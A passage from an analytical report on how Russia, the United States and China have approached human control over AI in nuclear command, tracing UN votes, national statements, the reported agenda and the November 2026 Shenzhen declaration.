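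Mennesson and Harjani describe China's reasoning on the nuclear resolution as similar to that of the other nuclear powers, even though China abstained. Abstaining was at least easier to reconcile with the Lima statement, which the resolution mentions with approval. In a white paper that November, China had also written that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that weapons systems must stay under human control, though it was referring to weapons in general.

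Egypt did not accept the nuclear powers' reasons. Its delegate told the committee that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious to win these governments over, but that they "still elected to turn their back" (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). India, which abstained, said at the same meeting that humans would make any Indian decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might improve nuclear command and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

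Russia's vote against the resolution does not by itself show that it rejects human control. Three of the governments that voted with Russia had already accepted human control, and they repeated the commitment while voting no. The record of separate votes is a little more informative. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists Russia, the United States, Britain and France as the countries that asked for votes on the resolution or its paragraphs. The Assembly voted separately on only two paragraphs: one on the technical failings of AI, such as hallucination, and one that put the subject on the next year's agenda. It did not vote separately on the demand for human control or on the mention of Lima. The four governments seem to have objected more to the description of AI as unreliable, and to the prospect of returning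 to the subject every year, than to the principle of human control.

The three Western powers restated their own commitment when they explained why they rejected the resolution, but Russia, which also rejected it, offered no alternative in its explanation.

### The 2026 review conference

Russia submitted a national report before the NPT review conference, which was held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on that report, quotes a passage in which Russia recalls that its doctrine reserves the decision on nuclear use to the president. Russia adds that it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including strict control by its top military and political leaders, and that this approach remains "an absolute constant" amid technological progress.

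The commentary calls this encouraging and compares it with the Western commitment of 2022 and the Lima statement. It adds that, to its author's knowledge, Russia had not made such a statement before. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, also lists the passage among the nuclear powers' commitments. According to the fact sheet, all five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT have now affirmed the principle in some form, resulting in a "broad but loose consensus".

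"Loose" is an accurate description, because the Russian sentence is wider than Lima's in some ways and weaker in others. It is wider because "the field of nuclear weapons" covers more than the decision to use them. It is weaker partly because "decisive" human involvement may leave a great deal to machines, as long as a person makes the final decision. The sentence also mentions only technological progress, not AI. And Russia is describing its existing practice, which it calls a constant, so it is hard to identify anything it would have to refrain from in future. (The same could be said of "maintain" in the Lima statement.) The fact sheet relies on a slightly different machine translation, which has "oversight" by the leadership where the commentary has "control", so it would be unwise to rely much on either word.

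The Trump administration also restated US policy in its May 2026 national report, writing that it would retain a human "in the loop" in all cases for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. France referred to the 2022 commitment. China had not submitted a report when *Messages from Moscow* appeared, shortly before the conference opened.

Several groups of non-nuclear states had asked in their own papers for language on AI and nuclear decisions, and *Messages from Moscow* suggested that this had become a possible area of agreement. But the conference ended without an outcome document, so the parties did not adopt any language on AI that its drafts may have contained.

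Moscow and Beijing do not seem to have taken a joint position either. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet collects each nuclear power's statements on the subject, and its entries for Russia and China include no joint statement. This is only indirect evidence, but a joint affirmation of human control would have been a bigger event than either country's separate one, and it would be odd for the list to omit it.

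In the same national report, Russia was much less forthcoming about what might follow from such a statement. It wrote that an "ill-considered policy" on transparency could increase strategic risks instead of reducing them. According to *Messages from Moscow*, it also made clear that it would not work on measures to reduce nuclear risks through the group of five nuclear powers, although it listed some that it would continue to observe, such as notifications and lines of communication. This is hard to reconcile with its position the previous October, when it argued that the General Assembly was the wrong place to discuss AI in nuclear command because nuclear powers should do so first. By April, it had also rejected risk-reduction work in the standing group where those powers could have held that discussion.

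### What Russia means by human control

Russia has explained its general idea of human control in two papers for the UN, one written before the review conference and one just after it. They are the best guide to what Russia might mean by "human control" in a joint text, although neither is about nuclear command.

Russia's earlier statement was its reply to the UN General Assembly's request, in a resolution of December 2024, for governments' views on military AI. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia called human control of weapons that use AI "an important constraint" and held that the human who decides to use force bears the responsibility for it. But it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. About a year later, it described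 its own nuclear practice in terms of human "involvement and judgment". These positions are consistent because Russia is willing to use such words about itself in a document where no one else has a say in their meaning, but resists a shared text in which others could hold it to them.

In the second paper, from June 2026, Russia (2026) writes that each state determines its own forms of human control, and that these "are not necessarily ensured exclusively through direct control". It lists some possible methods. A person may be able to step in and switch a system off. But a state may also make the system more reliable, limit its targets or the area and time in which it operates, test it under real conditions, train its operators, or supervise how its parts are manufactured and eventually scrapped.

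Most engineers would agree that these are sensible precautions, but the list is very broad as an account of human control because several items are finished before the system is used. A carefully tested weapon that chose its own targets within a set area might count as being under human control. If Russia applied the same idea to nuclear command, it could be argued that a leader who switched on Perimeter at the start of a crisis had controlled everything that followed, with or without officers in the bunker. Russia has not said that it would apply the idea this way, and its nuclear statement, which emphasises the country's highest leadership, suggests a stricter standard. Anyone negotiating a joint sentence with Russia would want to know which of the two ideas Russia meant.

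The June paper is also more positive about AI than the Assembly was. The Assembly was concerned that AI would leave leaders less time to act in a nuclear crisis, whereas Russia names faster decision-making and analysis of information as a main advantage. Russia objects to making reliability a subject of the talks because it considers the term subjective, even though greater reliability comes first on its own list of methods.

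According to the paper, discussing restrictions is premature until governments share a basic vocabulary, and exchanges of information must be voluntary. Russia dismisses "responsible" use of military AI as a Western standard designed to hold other countries back, and it describes the summits on that theme as "destructive". China declined to sign the final document of one of these summits, held in Seoul in 2024. Russia prefers bodies that work by consensus, above all the UN group in Geneva on autonomous weapons, where it can block a text it dislikes.

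### Why Russia was not part of the Lima statement

The simpler of two explanations for Russia's absence in November 2024 is that Lima was a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. Russia belongs to APEC, which was holding its summit there, but Putin did not attend. Biden's last known conversation with Putin was shortly before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Washington had broken off its talks with Moscow on strategic stability. The day after the Lima meeting, American newspapers reported that Biden had allowed Ukraine to fire US long-range missiles into Russia. It is difficult to imagine the two governments drafting any statement on nuclear restraint together that weekend.

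The other explanation is that Moscow objected to the substance, and there is evidence for that too. Russia did not answer the State Department's request in the six months before Lima, although it could have issued a statement alone, without meeting any Americans. In October 2025 it argued that any commitment in this field was speculative until the terms had been defined, which would rule out both the Lima statement and resolution 80/23. Russia may also have had a system of its own that it did not want to discuss.

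The war and the format of the meeting are enough to explain Russia's absence from the Lima statement, which nobody had asked it to join. They explain less well Russia's long silence around that time. Bad relations with Washington may have played a part, since Russia had for some time tied arms control to the war in Ukraine, and answering an American appeal would have looked like a favour. But relations were still poor in April 2026, when Russia published its sentence on human involvement. That sentence is also the best evidence that Russia never objected to the principle. It had objected to other governments' texts and forums, and to definitions it had not helped to write.

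By the autumn 2026 talks, Russia had already stated a version of the principle itself, so extending the Lima statement to Russia in a three-way text that merely repeated the principle would have added little substance. The new element would have been Russia's agreement to wording shared with the United States and China, which it had avoided until then. A meeting of the three leaders was at least a better setting for that than the General Assembly, because only nuclear powers would take part and Russia could veto any wording.

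## The three-way agenda reported in November 2026

The three-way meeting came about because Trump wanted to discuss nuclear weapons with Putin and Xi together, and because the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces had expired in February. A newspaper first reported that AI was on the agenda eight days before the leaders met, and the evidence for this is much thinner than for the rest of the agenda.

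### After New START

New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sharing data, though it said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. It had never applied to China. Trump's first administration tried in 2020 to bring China into talks on a successor, but China refused.

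In 2026 Trump called his goal "denuclearization". Diplomats mostly use the word for North Korea giving up its nuclear weapons, but Trump applies it to the arsenals of the big powers. Details of what this would involve "remain scant", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, an account of his visit to Beijing in May. On the flight, Trump rejected a reporter's suggestion that he meant an extension of New START that somehow included China. By then the United States had given Russia and China proposals on possible first steps, and had also shared proposals among the five NPT nuclear powers.

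Trump also counted four possible meetings with Xi in 2026 at which he could raise the subject. One was the APEC summit in Shenzhen, which Putin could attend because Russia is an APEC member. On 8 November Trump told reporters that he expected to see both men there. "We'll talk a lot of things, including denuclearization," he said, as quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *Trump Says He Will Discuss Denuclearization With Putin, Xi Jinping in China* (2026).

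### What the newspaper reported

Three days later the *South China Morning Post* reported that officials of the three countries had spent several weeks working out the agenda and protocol for such a meeting. The officials were concentrating on areas where the three could agree, particularly the role of AI in nuclear command and control, and one possible result was an agreement on controlling its use there. Vesti, Russian state television's news site, published one of the fuller summaries, *Россия, США и Китай обсуждают контроль над ИИ в сфере ядерных вооружений* (2026).

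Working groups were also considering a joint statement against nuclear war. All three governments had signed one in January 2022, so it would have been easy to repeat. 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026), from Sputnik's Chinese service, adds that the groups had discussed AI in "critical weapons systems" but does not define the phrase. It might mean nuclear missiles and the bombers that carry them, or it might also cover conventional weapons, a far broader subject than who decides on nuclear use.

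Vesti lists one more item, which other outlets mostly passed over: a possible ban on using AI for cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications. The Lima statement covers what a government does with its own weapons, whereas this ban would restrict what it does to other countries' systems. It would also address a danger that human control alone does not remove, since a president with full control of the decision could still order a strike based on warning data that an intruder had falsified. But a human hacker could do the same damage without AI, and governments that want to keep spying on command systems would find it hard to give up the ability to disable them, because both require much the same access.

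Коммерсантъ reports that the war in Ukraine and the denuclearization of North Korea were no longer on the agenda. 김 (2026), in *‘AI핵무기’ 주요 의제로…미·중·러, APEC서 공동성명 조율 중*, a story in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo, describes the same change as a move from sensitive disputes to questions of global governance on which the three countries could agree fairly easily. This is a plausible way to prepare a summit that has to produce something on a fixed date. On this account, AI got onto the agenda because it was an easy subject to agree on, whatever its importance.

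The claim about an AI agreement became slightly stronger as other outlets repeated the story. Vesti's summary describes an agreement as one possible outcome, and Sputnik's Chinese service describes it as something the talks might produce within a broader agenda. Коммерсантъ presents it as the purpose of the talks. Someone who read only the Коммерсантъ version would have expected much more from Shenzhen than the original newspaper's sources had suggested.

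### How good is the evidence?

At least five outlets in three languages carried the story within about four hours on 11 November. They all credit the *South China Morning Post*, so they amount to one source. Izvestia's *СМИ сообщили о согласовании повестки по ИИ в ядерной сфере* (2026), another Russian version, describes the *Post*'s informants as people familiar with the situation. That description does not show which of the three governments, if any, they worked for.

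Vesti prints a long quotation, attributed to "sources", that covers both the weeks of consultation and the focus on AI. In the Chinese version, the newspaper itself reports the consultations, and a single source makes the remark about AI. If the Chinese version is accurate, the central claim that AI was the focus of the three-way talks comes from one anonymous person.

The informants were quite possibly Chinese, or close to the Chinese side. They could explain Beijing's motives, saying that China saw progress on nuclear and strategic questions as a way to steady its whole relationship with the United States. The summaries contain nothing comparable about Moscow's motives. The *South China Morning Post* also has good access to Chinese officials, and Breaking Defense described it in 2023 as venerable and independent but "increasingly supportive of the Beijing regime". This doesn't make the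 story false, but China did not want to discuss warhead numbers, and a report that the talks were really about AI would have suited it.

The newspaper was wrong in its November 2023 scoop, in which Patrick and colleagues expected Biden and Xi to pledge a ban on AI in nuclear control, and that is a reason for caution about its 2026 story. The 2026 story was more careful. It described an attempt to agree on an agenda and some things that might result, so it is very hard to prove wrong. The leaders' declaration of 19 November doesn't mention AI, but this doesn't show whether talks took place, because the declaration would also have left AI out if talks had failed.

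Other facts make the story believable. The Kremlin confirmed that the three governments were discussing an agenda. Washington and Beijing were also starting a new round of their own dialogue on AI that week, so their officials were already working on the subject. But a source who knew about the two-way dialogue might have described it as part of the three-way preparations. Russia's involvement is the weakest part of the story, and it matters most to the question of whether the Lima statement was being extended to Russia.

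Officials probably discussed AI in nuclear command before Shenzhen. It is less certain that this was the focus of the talks, and any claim about whether the Russians took an active part in that discussion would be close to a guess.

### What the governments said openly

Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, commented more often than anyone in Washington or Beijing. On 28 September he called arms control a complex subject that needs long negotiations between experts, according to RIA Novosti's *В Кремле назвали диалог по контролю над вооружениями сложной темой* (2026). He told journalists the same day that Moscow knew Beijing's position on joining such talks and had not heard of any change, RIA Novosti reported separately.

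Peskov gave his fullest statement in an interview with Vesti on 21 October. He said that all three sides thought it would be good to meet, but that there was no clearly defined agenda yet. According to him, the Americans wanted to talk about nuclear disarmament and the Chinese did not. "We are ready for both," he added. He also objected to people calling the meeting a "new Yalta", after the 1945 conference where the Allied leaders settled much of the postwar order. In the week of the newspaper report, he confirmed that the three capitals were exchanging views on the agenda. On 17 November, two days before the leaders met, he said that Russia regarded China's position on arms control with understanding, according to Vedomosti's *Песков: РФ с пониманием относится к позиции КНР* (2026).

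Trump named denuclearization and an end to the war in Iran as subjects for discussion in Shenzhen. At a press conference in Paris on 10 November, Rubio said that Trump wanted the three-way meeting if it was possible, and that he thought the three should discuss the status of nuclear weapons in the world, among other topics (Коммерсантъ). The next day Rubio spoke to Wang Yi by telephone, at China's request. According to Open Magazine's *Rubio-Wang call puts Trump-Xi-Putin summit in focus* (2026), the State Department's readout lists "peace and denuclearisation" as shared objectives that the leaders might pursue in a three-way meeting with Russia.

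China said the least of the three, confirming that it was in contact with the others about a meeting but announcing no agenda. Open Magazine, an Indian weekly, reports that Beijing's account of the Rubio call differed from Washington's and left important questions unanswered. The claim that China and the United States shared an objective called denuclearization therefore comes only from the American readout.

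AI does not appear in any of these statements. Set beside the newspaper's report, they look like this:

| Topic | The newspaper's sources | The officials quoted above |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command and control | Focus of the talks | Not mentioned |
| Joint statement against nuclear war | Under discussion | Not mentioned |
| Ban on AI cyberattacks on command systems | Possible | Not mentioned |
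| Limits on the three arsenals | Wanted by Washington | Trump and Rubio want to discuss them; Peskov says China does not |
| War in Iran | Absent from the summaries | Named by Trump |

The two columns hardly overlap. The innocent explanation is that presidents and foreign ministers talk to the press about large aims while their staff look for a paragraph that everyone can sign, and that governments tend to keep quiet about a text until they have agreed on it. But the American officials had good reason to publicize an area of likely agreement, and they kept talking about the one subject that China was known to dislike.

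### What each of them wanted

The United States wanted limits on all three countries' nuclear arsenals, or at least talks about such limits. According to Vesti's summary, Washington pressed for stronger control of these weapons, which fits what Trump and Rubio said in public. Trump also had a political motive. His party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and *Summitry* (2026), a commentary from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, suggests that he wanted to reassert his importance on the world stage.

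China's position was an old one, and its own statements support Peskov's account. It has said repeatedly that it would consider disarmament talks only after Washington and Moscow had made cuts of their own. According to Vesti, China offered more transparency about the *use* of nuclear weapons as an alternative to negotiations on strategic stability. The offer was clever because talks about use would be awkward for the United States and Russia, which both keep open the option of using nuclear weapons first, while China declares that it never will. China would be in the awkward position if the talks were about numbers, since its arsenal is growing fastest.

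China was avoiding "strategic stability" in the arms-control sense, which refers to the nuclear balance, while promoting the phrase as a description of its relations with the United States. In May, Xi and Trump had agreed to build a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". *Wang Yi Has a Phone Call with U.S. Secretary of State* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents this as guidance for the whole relationship over the next three years and beyond. The State Department repeated the phrase in its November readout. An American official could read it as an opening for nuclear talks, while a Chinese official could read it as a promise of calm on trade and Taiwan. If the newspaper's sources were right about Beijing's motives, a modest nuclear text was useful to China mainly as a way to secure that wider calm. As host, China would also have wanted the summit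 to succeed. The Estonian commentary expected Xi to present himself as the responsible statesman who had brought the other two together.

Russia's position is the hardest to read because Peskov took care not to state a preference. Saying Russia was ready "for both" carried little risk for Moscow. As long as China refused to discuss disarmament, Russia would not have to show what it was prepared to give up, and Putin could look accommodating to Trump without falling out with Xi. By 17 November, Peskov had moved Russia slightly towards China's side by expressing understanding of its position. Russia also had its own reservations about the American format, since it has long argued that any arms control beyond two countries should include Britain and France. It could hope to gain mostly status from Shenzhen. The commentary describes Putin's prize as a seat beside the two major powers in a "G3".

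None of these aims depended on AI. It was a second-best topic for Washington, a safe substitute for Beijing, and for Moscow one more topic that would include Putin in the talks. Because no government particularly needed the item, it was easy to add to the agenda and would be easy to drop if the drafting became difficult. The same commentary, published six days before the summit, expressed doubt that the meeting would produce much of substance. It cited conflicting messages, chaotic coordination, and a run of recent summits, including Trump's 2025 meeting with Putin in Anchorage, that had raised expectations and delivered little.

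### Why AI was easier to discuss than warheads

The difference in size between the three arsenals is a large part of the answer. A common ceiling at the American level of about 3,700 warheads would have allowed China to expand its stockpile to about six times its size. At the Chinese level of about 620, the United States would have had to give up about 83 per cent of its stockpile and Russia about 86 per cent. A freeze at present numbers would have avoided both problems, but it would have required China to accept permanent inferiority in writing while it was expanding its arsenal to reduce that inferiority.

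Missile defence makes a cap on warheads harder to negotiate. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) warns that Golden Dome, the missile shield Trump announced in 2025, could set off a new arms race. China has the most to fear from a shield because it has the smallest arsenal of the three countries, and so would have the fewest missiles left to get through after a first strike. It could therefore argue that it cannot discuss a cap while the United States is free to build interceptors. The United States would then have to agree to negotiate over Golden Dome or stop pursuing a cap.

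A statement about AI avoids these difficulties. The same sentence can apply to an arsenal of 600 warheads and one of 4,000 without ranking the three countries, and it doesn't require them to count warheads, dismantle anything or admit inspectors to missile bases. All three governments also claimed to follow some version of human control already, so the negotiators would only have had to agree on the wording.

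Chatham House had reached a similar conclusion in May, before Trump's visit to Beijing. It expected the two presidents to avoid discussing China's growing arsenal, but thought they could make important progress by telling each other which AI-related risks of nuclear escalation worried them. Such an exchange would be more useful than another affirmation of human control, since each side might learn something it could not have guessed.

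That same month, however, Amber Wang (2026), one of the reporters on the 2023 scoop, wrote in *Could military AI use be on the agenda*, in the *South China Morning Post*, that the two sides might struggle to reach a consensus on the military use of AI. Agreement is easier if the subject is limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China are competing in military AI, and a limit on drones or targeting software would take away an advantage from one of them. Leaving the nuclear decision to a person, as Biden and Xi had already agreed to do in 2024, requires neither country to give up anything it is known to want. Agreement becomes harder again once the text also covers warning systems or the "critical weapons systems" that the working groups reportedly discussed.

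### No known reference to Lima

No known source has said that the 2026 talks used the Lima statement as their starting point. Lima is not mentioned in the accounts of the newspaper's report by Vesti, Коммерсантъ and Sputnik's Chinese service, or in the statements by Trump, Rubio and Peskov. The summaries are weak evidence because an editor shortening a long article cuts background paragraphs first. Still, if an informant had said that the three governments were working from the sentence Biden and Xi affirmed, that would have been one of the more newsworthy details, and at least one outlet should have kept it.

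The reported wording, "the role of AI in nuclear command and control", also does not show whether officials were drafting from the Lima sentence. It covers a wider subject than that sentence, but officials might have described their work that way to a journalist in either case.

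## The Shenzhen declaration of 19 November 2026

Trump, Xi and Putin met for about 90 minutes at a lakeside villa in Shenzhen on the afternoon of 19 November. The "Declaration toward Peace" released afterwards is about 220 words long in English. It has four numbered points, the last on nuclear weapons, and mentions neither AI nor human control.

### The four points

The text that Xinhua published opens with thanks to China for hosting the summit and a commitment to "maintaining strategic stability and international security". In the numbered points, the three leaders:

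1. commit themselves to reforming the United Nations so that it can respond better to global challenges;
2. plan to increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products, and reaffirm the importance of stable energy flows;
3. call state consent and the immunity of state officials paramount, and agree that the International Criminal Court (ICC) and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction;
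4. reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The first two points are vague. The leaders do not specify any UN reforms. The promise of more fuel came while the United States and Iran were both blockading the waters around the Strait of Hormuz, and it includes no quantities.

The third is much sharper, which shows that the drafters could write a pointed sentence when all three leaders wanted one. "State consent" here means that a court should have no power over countries that have not accepted it, and none of the three countries belongs to the ICC. The court issued a warrant for Putin in March 2023 over the abduction of Ukrainian children, and Trump's administration has imposed sanctions on the court. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think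 tank, called this pushback against international courts "the most interesting aspect" of the summit in Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The fourth point is 36 words long. Before the summit, anonymous sources had named several nuclear subjects to the *South China Morning Post*, and American officials had publicly named another. Of these, only the statement against nuclear war appeared in the text as described.

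| Nuclear subject raised before the summit | Who raised it | In the declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement against nuclear war | The newspaper's sources | Yes |
| AI in nuclear command and control | The newspaper's sources | No |
| Ban on AI cyberattacks on command systems | The newspaper's sources | No |
| "Denuclearization", or limits on arsenals | Trump and Rubio | No, only a dialogue on risks |

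### A formula from 1985

Reagan was already using the line that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought before he and Gorbachev put it in their joint statement in Geneva in November 1985. By this principle, neither side can win a nuclear war, so any plan that depends on winning one is unacceptable. The principle does not forbid using nuclear weapons or threatening to use them, so states that rely on nuclear deterrence can endorse it comfortably.

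Unlike the Lima sentence, the principle that nobody would win a nuclear war does not address who, or what, decides to use nuclear weapons. A government could accept either principle without the other. The Soviet designers of Perimeter could have fully agreed that nobody would win a nuclear war and still have left part of the launch process to machines.

The formula has a mixed record. Croucher (2026) recalls in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, a sardonic line-by-line commentary for Newsweek, that in 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev welcomed an agreement to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals. That December they signed a treaty abolishing their intermediate-range missiles. In June 2021 Biden and Putin repeated the formula and paired it with a dialogue on strategic stability, much as the Shenzhen text pairs it with a dialogue on nuclear risks. American and Russian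 officials met three times for the stability dialogue, according to the Arms Control Association. On 3 January 2022 the leaders of all five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, including Putin and Xi, endorsed the formula, and 52 days later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Nobody can show that the words caused the agreements of 1987 or reduced the number of nuclear threats after 2022. The agreements came from long negotiations between two governments that wanted them.

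The five leaders had also promised more in 2022 than the three did in Shenzhen. They said they would maintain and strengthen national measures to prevent the "unauthorized or unintended use" of nuclear weapons, and repeated that they did not target these weapons at one another. A launch set off by a faulty machine would be an unintended use, so the 2022 statement came closer to addressing AI in nuclear command, though it did not mention AI. Russia and China had therefore already accepted this wording, which the Shenzhen text leaves out.

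### Three governments, three accounts

China and Russia released the declaration. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026) credits Chinese state media and the Kremlin, and Croucher also describes the text as distributed by those two countries. The Associated Press story *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin* (Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani, 2026) reports that all three governments published readouts, which "reflected more symbolism than substance". But its details come from Xinhua, the Kremlin and Trump's own remarks, not from an American readout.

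The Chinese and Russian versions differ only in small ways. Each title puts the publishing country first, and the Russian one calls the document a declaration "on peace", where Xinhua's English has "toward Peace". In RIA Novosti's *Россия, США и Китай приняли декларацию по итогам трехсторонних переговоров* (2026), the leaders "expressed commitment" to strategic stability, while in the English they "committed" to maintaining it. The Russian version states that a nuclear war can have no winners and must never be "unleashed", wording Moscow has used since the 1980s. RIA Novosti's list of the main provisions matches Xinhua's four points and does not mention AI.

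The leaders' public accounts of their conversation show that the declaration left out a good deal. Xinhua reported that Xi called the talks positive and fruitful and said the three had agreed that major powers should take every country's legitimate security concerns seriously. The Arms Control Association used the Chinese readout and Putin's press conference to compile a list of other subjects they discussed. The list covers Ukraine, the Middle East, the Korean peninsula, freedom of navigation, the law of the sea and the ICC, but not AI.

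Trump said in his opening remarks that the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons and the risk of their use. He mentioned AI that day only to say that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for it were good.

Putin did not mention AI when the first questioner at his press conference asked what the leaders had discussed. He later said that AI creates both opportunities and threats. "We also talked about this today at the three-way meeting," he added, according to *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026) in Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper. RT's *Путин назвал безопасность главным условием развития ИИ* (2026) reports that he said "in general everyone agreed" on the need to pay attention to some areas of AI use to prevent threats to security.

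Putin's remark is the only known statement by anyone in the room that the three leaders discussed AI together. Because he made it publicly and on the same day, it is better evidence than an anonymous briefing that the subject reached the leaders. It still falls well short of confirming the newspaper's story, because Putin did not mention nuclear weapons, and "some areas" could as easily mean cyberattacks, drones or terrorism as nuclear command. He also had a reason to overstate the importance of the exchange, since it placed Russia in a conversation about AI with the two countries that lead the field.

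No known Chinese or American account supports Putin's. The Arms Control Association left AI off its list even though it drew partly on his press conference, so the list is evidently incomplete and the omission should not count for much.

Three days before the summit, Alexei Maslov, who directs the Institute of Asian and African Countries at Moscow State University, called AI "a very likely topic" in Vesti's *Эксперт назвал одну из важных тем, которую обсудят в Шэньчжэне* (2026). He pointed out that China's rules on the ethical use of AI, including in security, are meant to ensure that people make the key decisions from their own experience and do not rely on AI's data alone. He also thought the Americans were worried about AI in China's defence industry. Vesti had carried the newspaper's report five days earlier, so his forecast is not independent support for it.

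### "Nobody would be forced to comply"

Putin acknowledged that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and said that nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions, Reuters reported. This is accurate, but by reminding journalists within hours that compliance was optional, he made the declaration less embarrassing to break.

He was warmer about the meeting than about the text. In a transcript printed by the Russian newspaper Zavtra, *Владимир Путин: «После ударов по Крымскому мосту договариваться не будем…»*, he says that the leaders reached "if not agreement, then mutual understanding" on several key subjects. After the prepared speeches, they moved on to a free discussion that he thought hardly anyone had expected. He hoped the talks would continue, in this format or another, but when asked what would happen next, he said only God knew.

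Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi came closest to announcing an official next step. He said the three countries would continue working-level coordination after what he called the "peace summit", and that their leaders had established a "new paradigm" for dealing with one another. Officials would have to draft any text on AI through that coordination, but Wang gave no subjects, names or dates for it.

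Specialists were mostly polite but unimpressed. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, called the reaffirmation of the 1985 formula "positive" but added, "We need much more than rhetoric." Analysts had not expected major arms control results, according to Lotz's (2026) Axios report, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*. The China specialist Bonnie Glaser was more favorable, arguing in the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral: Not Yalta but not nothing* that the promised dialogue is the most consequential item in the text and should be judged by whether it convenes and produces anything concrete.

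Others objected to the meeting more than to its result. Charles Schumer, the Democratic leader in the US Senate, called the meeting "a historic embarrassment". Eyal thought Putin had escaped "pariah status" while Trump had gained a photo opportunity he did not need.

### Why the text omits AI

No participant has explained the omission. There are at least four possible reasons, and the evidence for them is uneven.

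The best-supported explanation for AI's omission is that the governments wanted a general text. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, told the Associated Press that Beijing's priority was to steer the meeting away from specifics. The White House had set low expectations, and Putin admitted to modest aims. The declaration also omits other subjects that the leaders discussed. Trump and Putin both raised Ukraine, but the declaration does not mention it, Iran or freedom of navigation.

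Still, a sentence on human control can be as general as anything the leaders signed, and the Lima sentence would have added fewer than twenty words. The documents suggest, though no official has said so, that the declaration included the 1985 formula on nuclear war but not human control because all three countries had already accepted a text only for the formula. Drafters who wanted no surprises could copy it from the statement of January 2022. For human control, they would have had to choose between the Lima wording, the broader American commitment and Russia's own sentence from the spring, and then settle the translation.

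A second possibility is that Washington and Beijing preferred to discuss AI without Russia. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly good. They were starting a new round of their own AI dialogue that week, Trump spoke of agreeing on guardrails with Xi alone, and Bessent described a Trump–Xi understanding on military AI the next day. Putin's account counts against a strict division, since he described AI as part of the three-way meeting too. Leaving Russia out would also be odd for nuclear command in particular, because Russia has the largest arsenal and matters at least as much as China.

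The three may also have tried and failed to agree on a sentence. There is no direct evidence of this, such as a report of a rejected draft, but the governments' records make it plausible. Russia had called such commitments premature in 2025, and China did not endorse the Seoul pledge in 2024.

They disagreed on other nuclear questions. Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026) reported that in May, Xi and Putin jointly declared that Trump's planned missile shield threatened strategic stability, and criticised Washington for letting New START expire. Six months later, all three leaders committed to maintaining strategic stability without mentioning the shield or the treaty. Disagreement over substance therefore did not stop them from signing a phrase that each could interpret differently, and it need not have stopped them from doing the same with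 human control.

Lack of time is the weakest explanation. The agenda was still unsettled in the week before the summit, but the officials already had the Lima sentence. Time would have been a serious obstacle only if they had been attempting something more ambitious, like the ban on AI cyberattacks.

The newspaper's sources may also have exaggerated the place of AI in the preparations, in which case its absence from the declaration needs no special explanation. It seems most likely that the drafters deliberately kept the declaration general and reused existing wording. That would explain the absence of AI whether the work on it was serious or slight.

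### The promised dialogue

The dialogue is the only part of the fourth point that commits the three governments to do something. It has no date, venue or agenda, as Croucher points out, and the leaders named no delegations. It is not a negotiation, so officials could continue it for years without being expected to produce a text.

"Reducing nuclear risks" is broad enough to include AI. Sullivan had described the Lima statement as risk reduction, and Glaser suggests that the three countries could discuss crisis communication, doctrine and "the dangers posed by new technologies". Russia had told the General Assembly that nuclear powers should be the first to discuss AI in nuclear command, and a dialogue among three of them would fit that position. But Russia had also insisted on treating AI as part of strategic stability as a whole. If it still does, talks about AI could quickly turn to the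 missile shield.

AI would also have to compete with more urgent business. Trump ordered the Pentagon in 2025 to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, and American and Chinese officials have met quietly this year over US allegations that China has already resumed testing. Glaser thinks this dispute could quickly erode confidence if nobody addresses it. The dialogue's other subject, preventing proliferation, concerns weapons that other countries might acquire, not how these three command their own.

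There is a slight sign that China may be more willing to talk than before. In a statement released by Xinhua before the meeting, Xi called for the complete prohibition and eventual destruction of nuclear weapons, which is standard Chinese policy. The Arms Control Association noticed that he did not repeat the usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. China may now be raising that condition in private. Trump told Fox News that morning that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". That cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, still nearly three times China's stockpile.

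The lack of a meeting in the two weeks after Shenzhen means very little, because the dialogue that Biden and Putin announced in June 2021 first met six weeks later.

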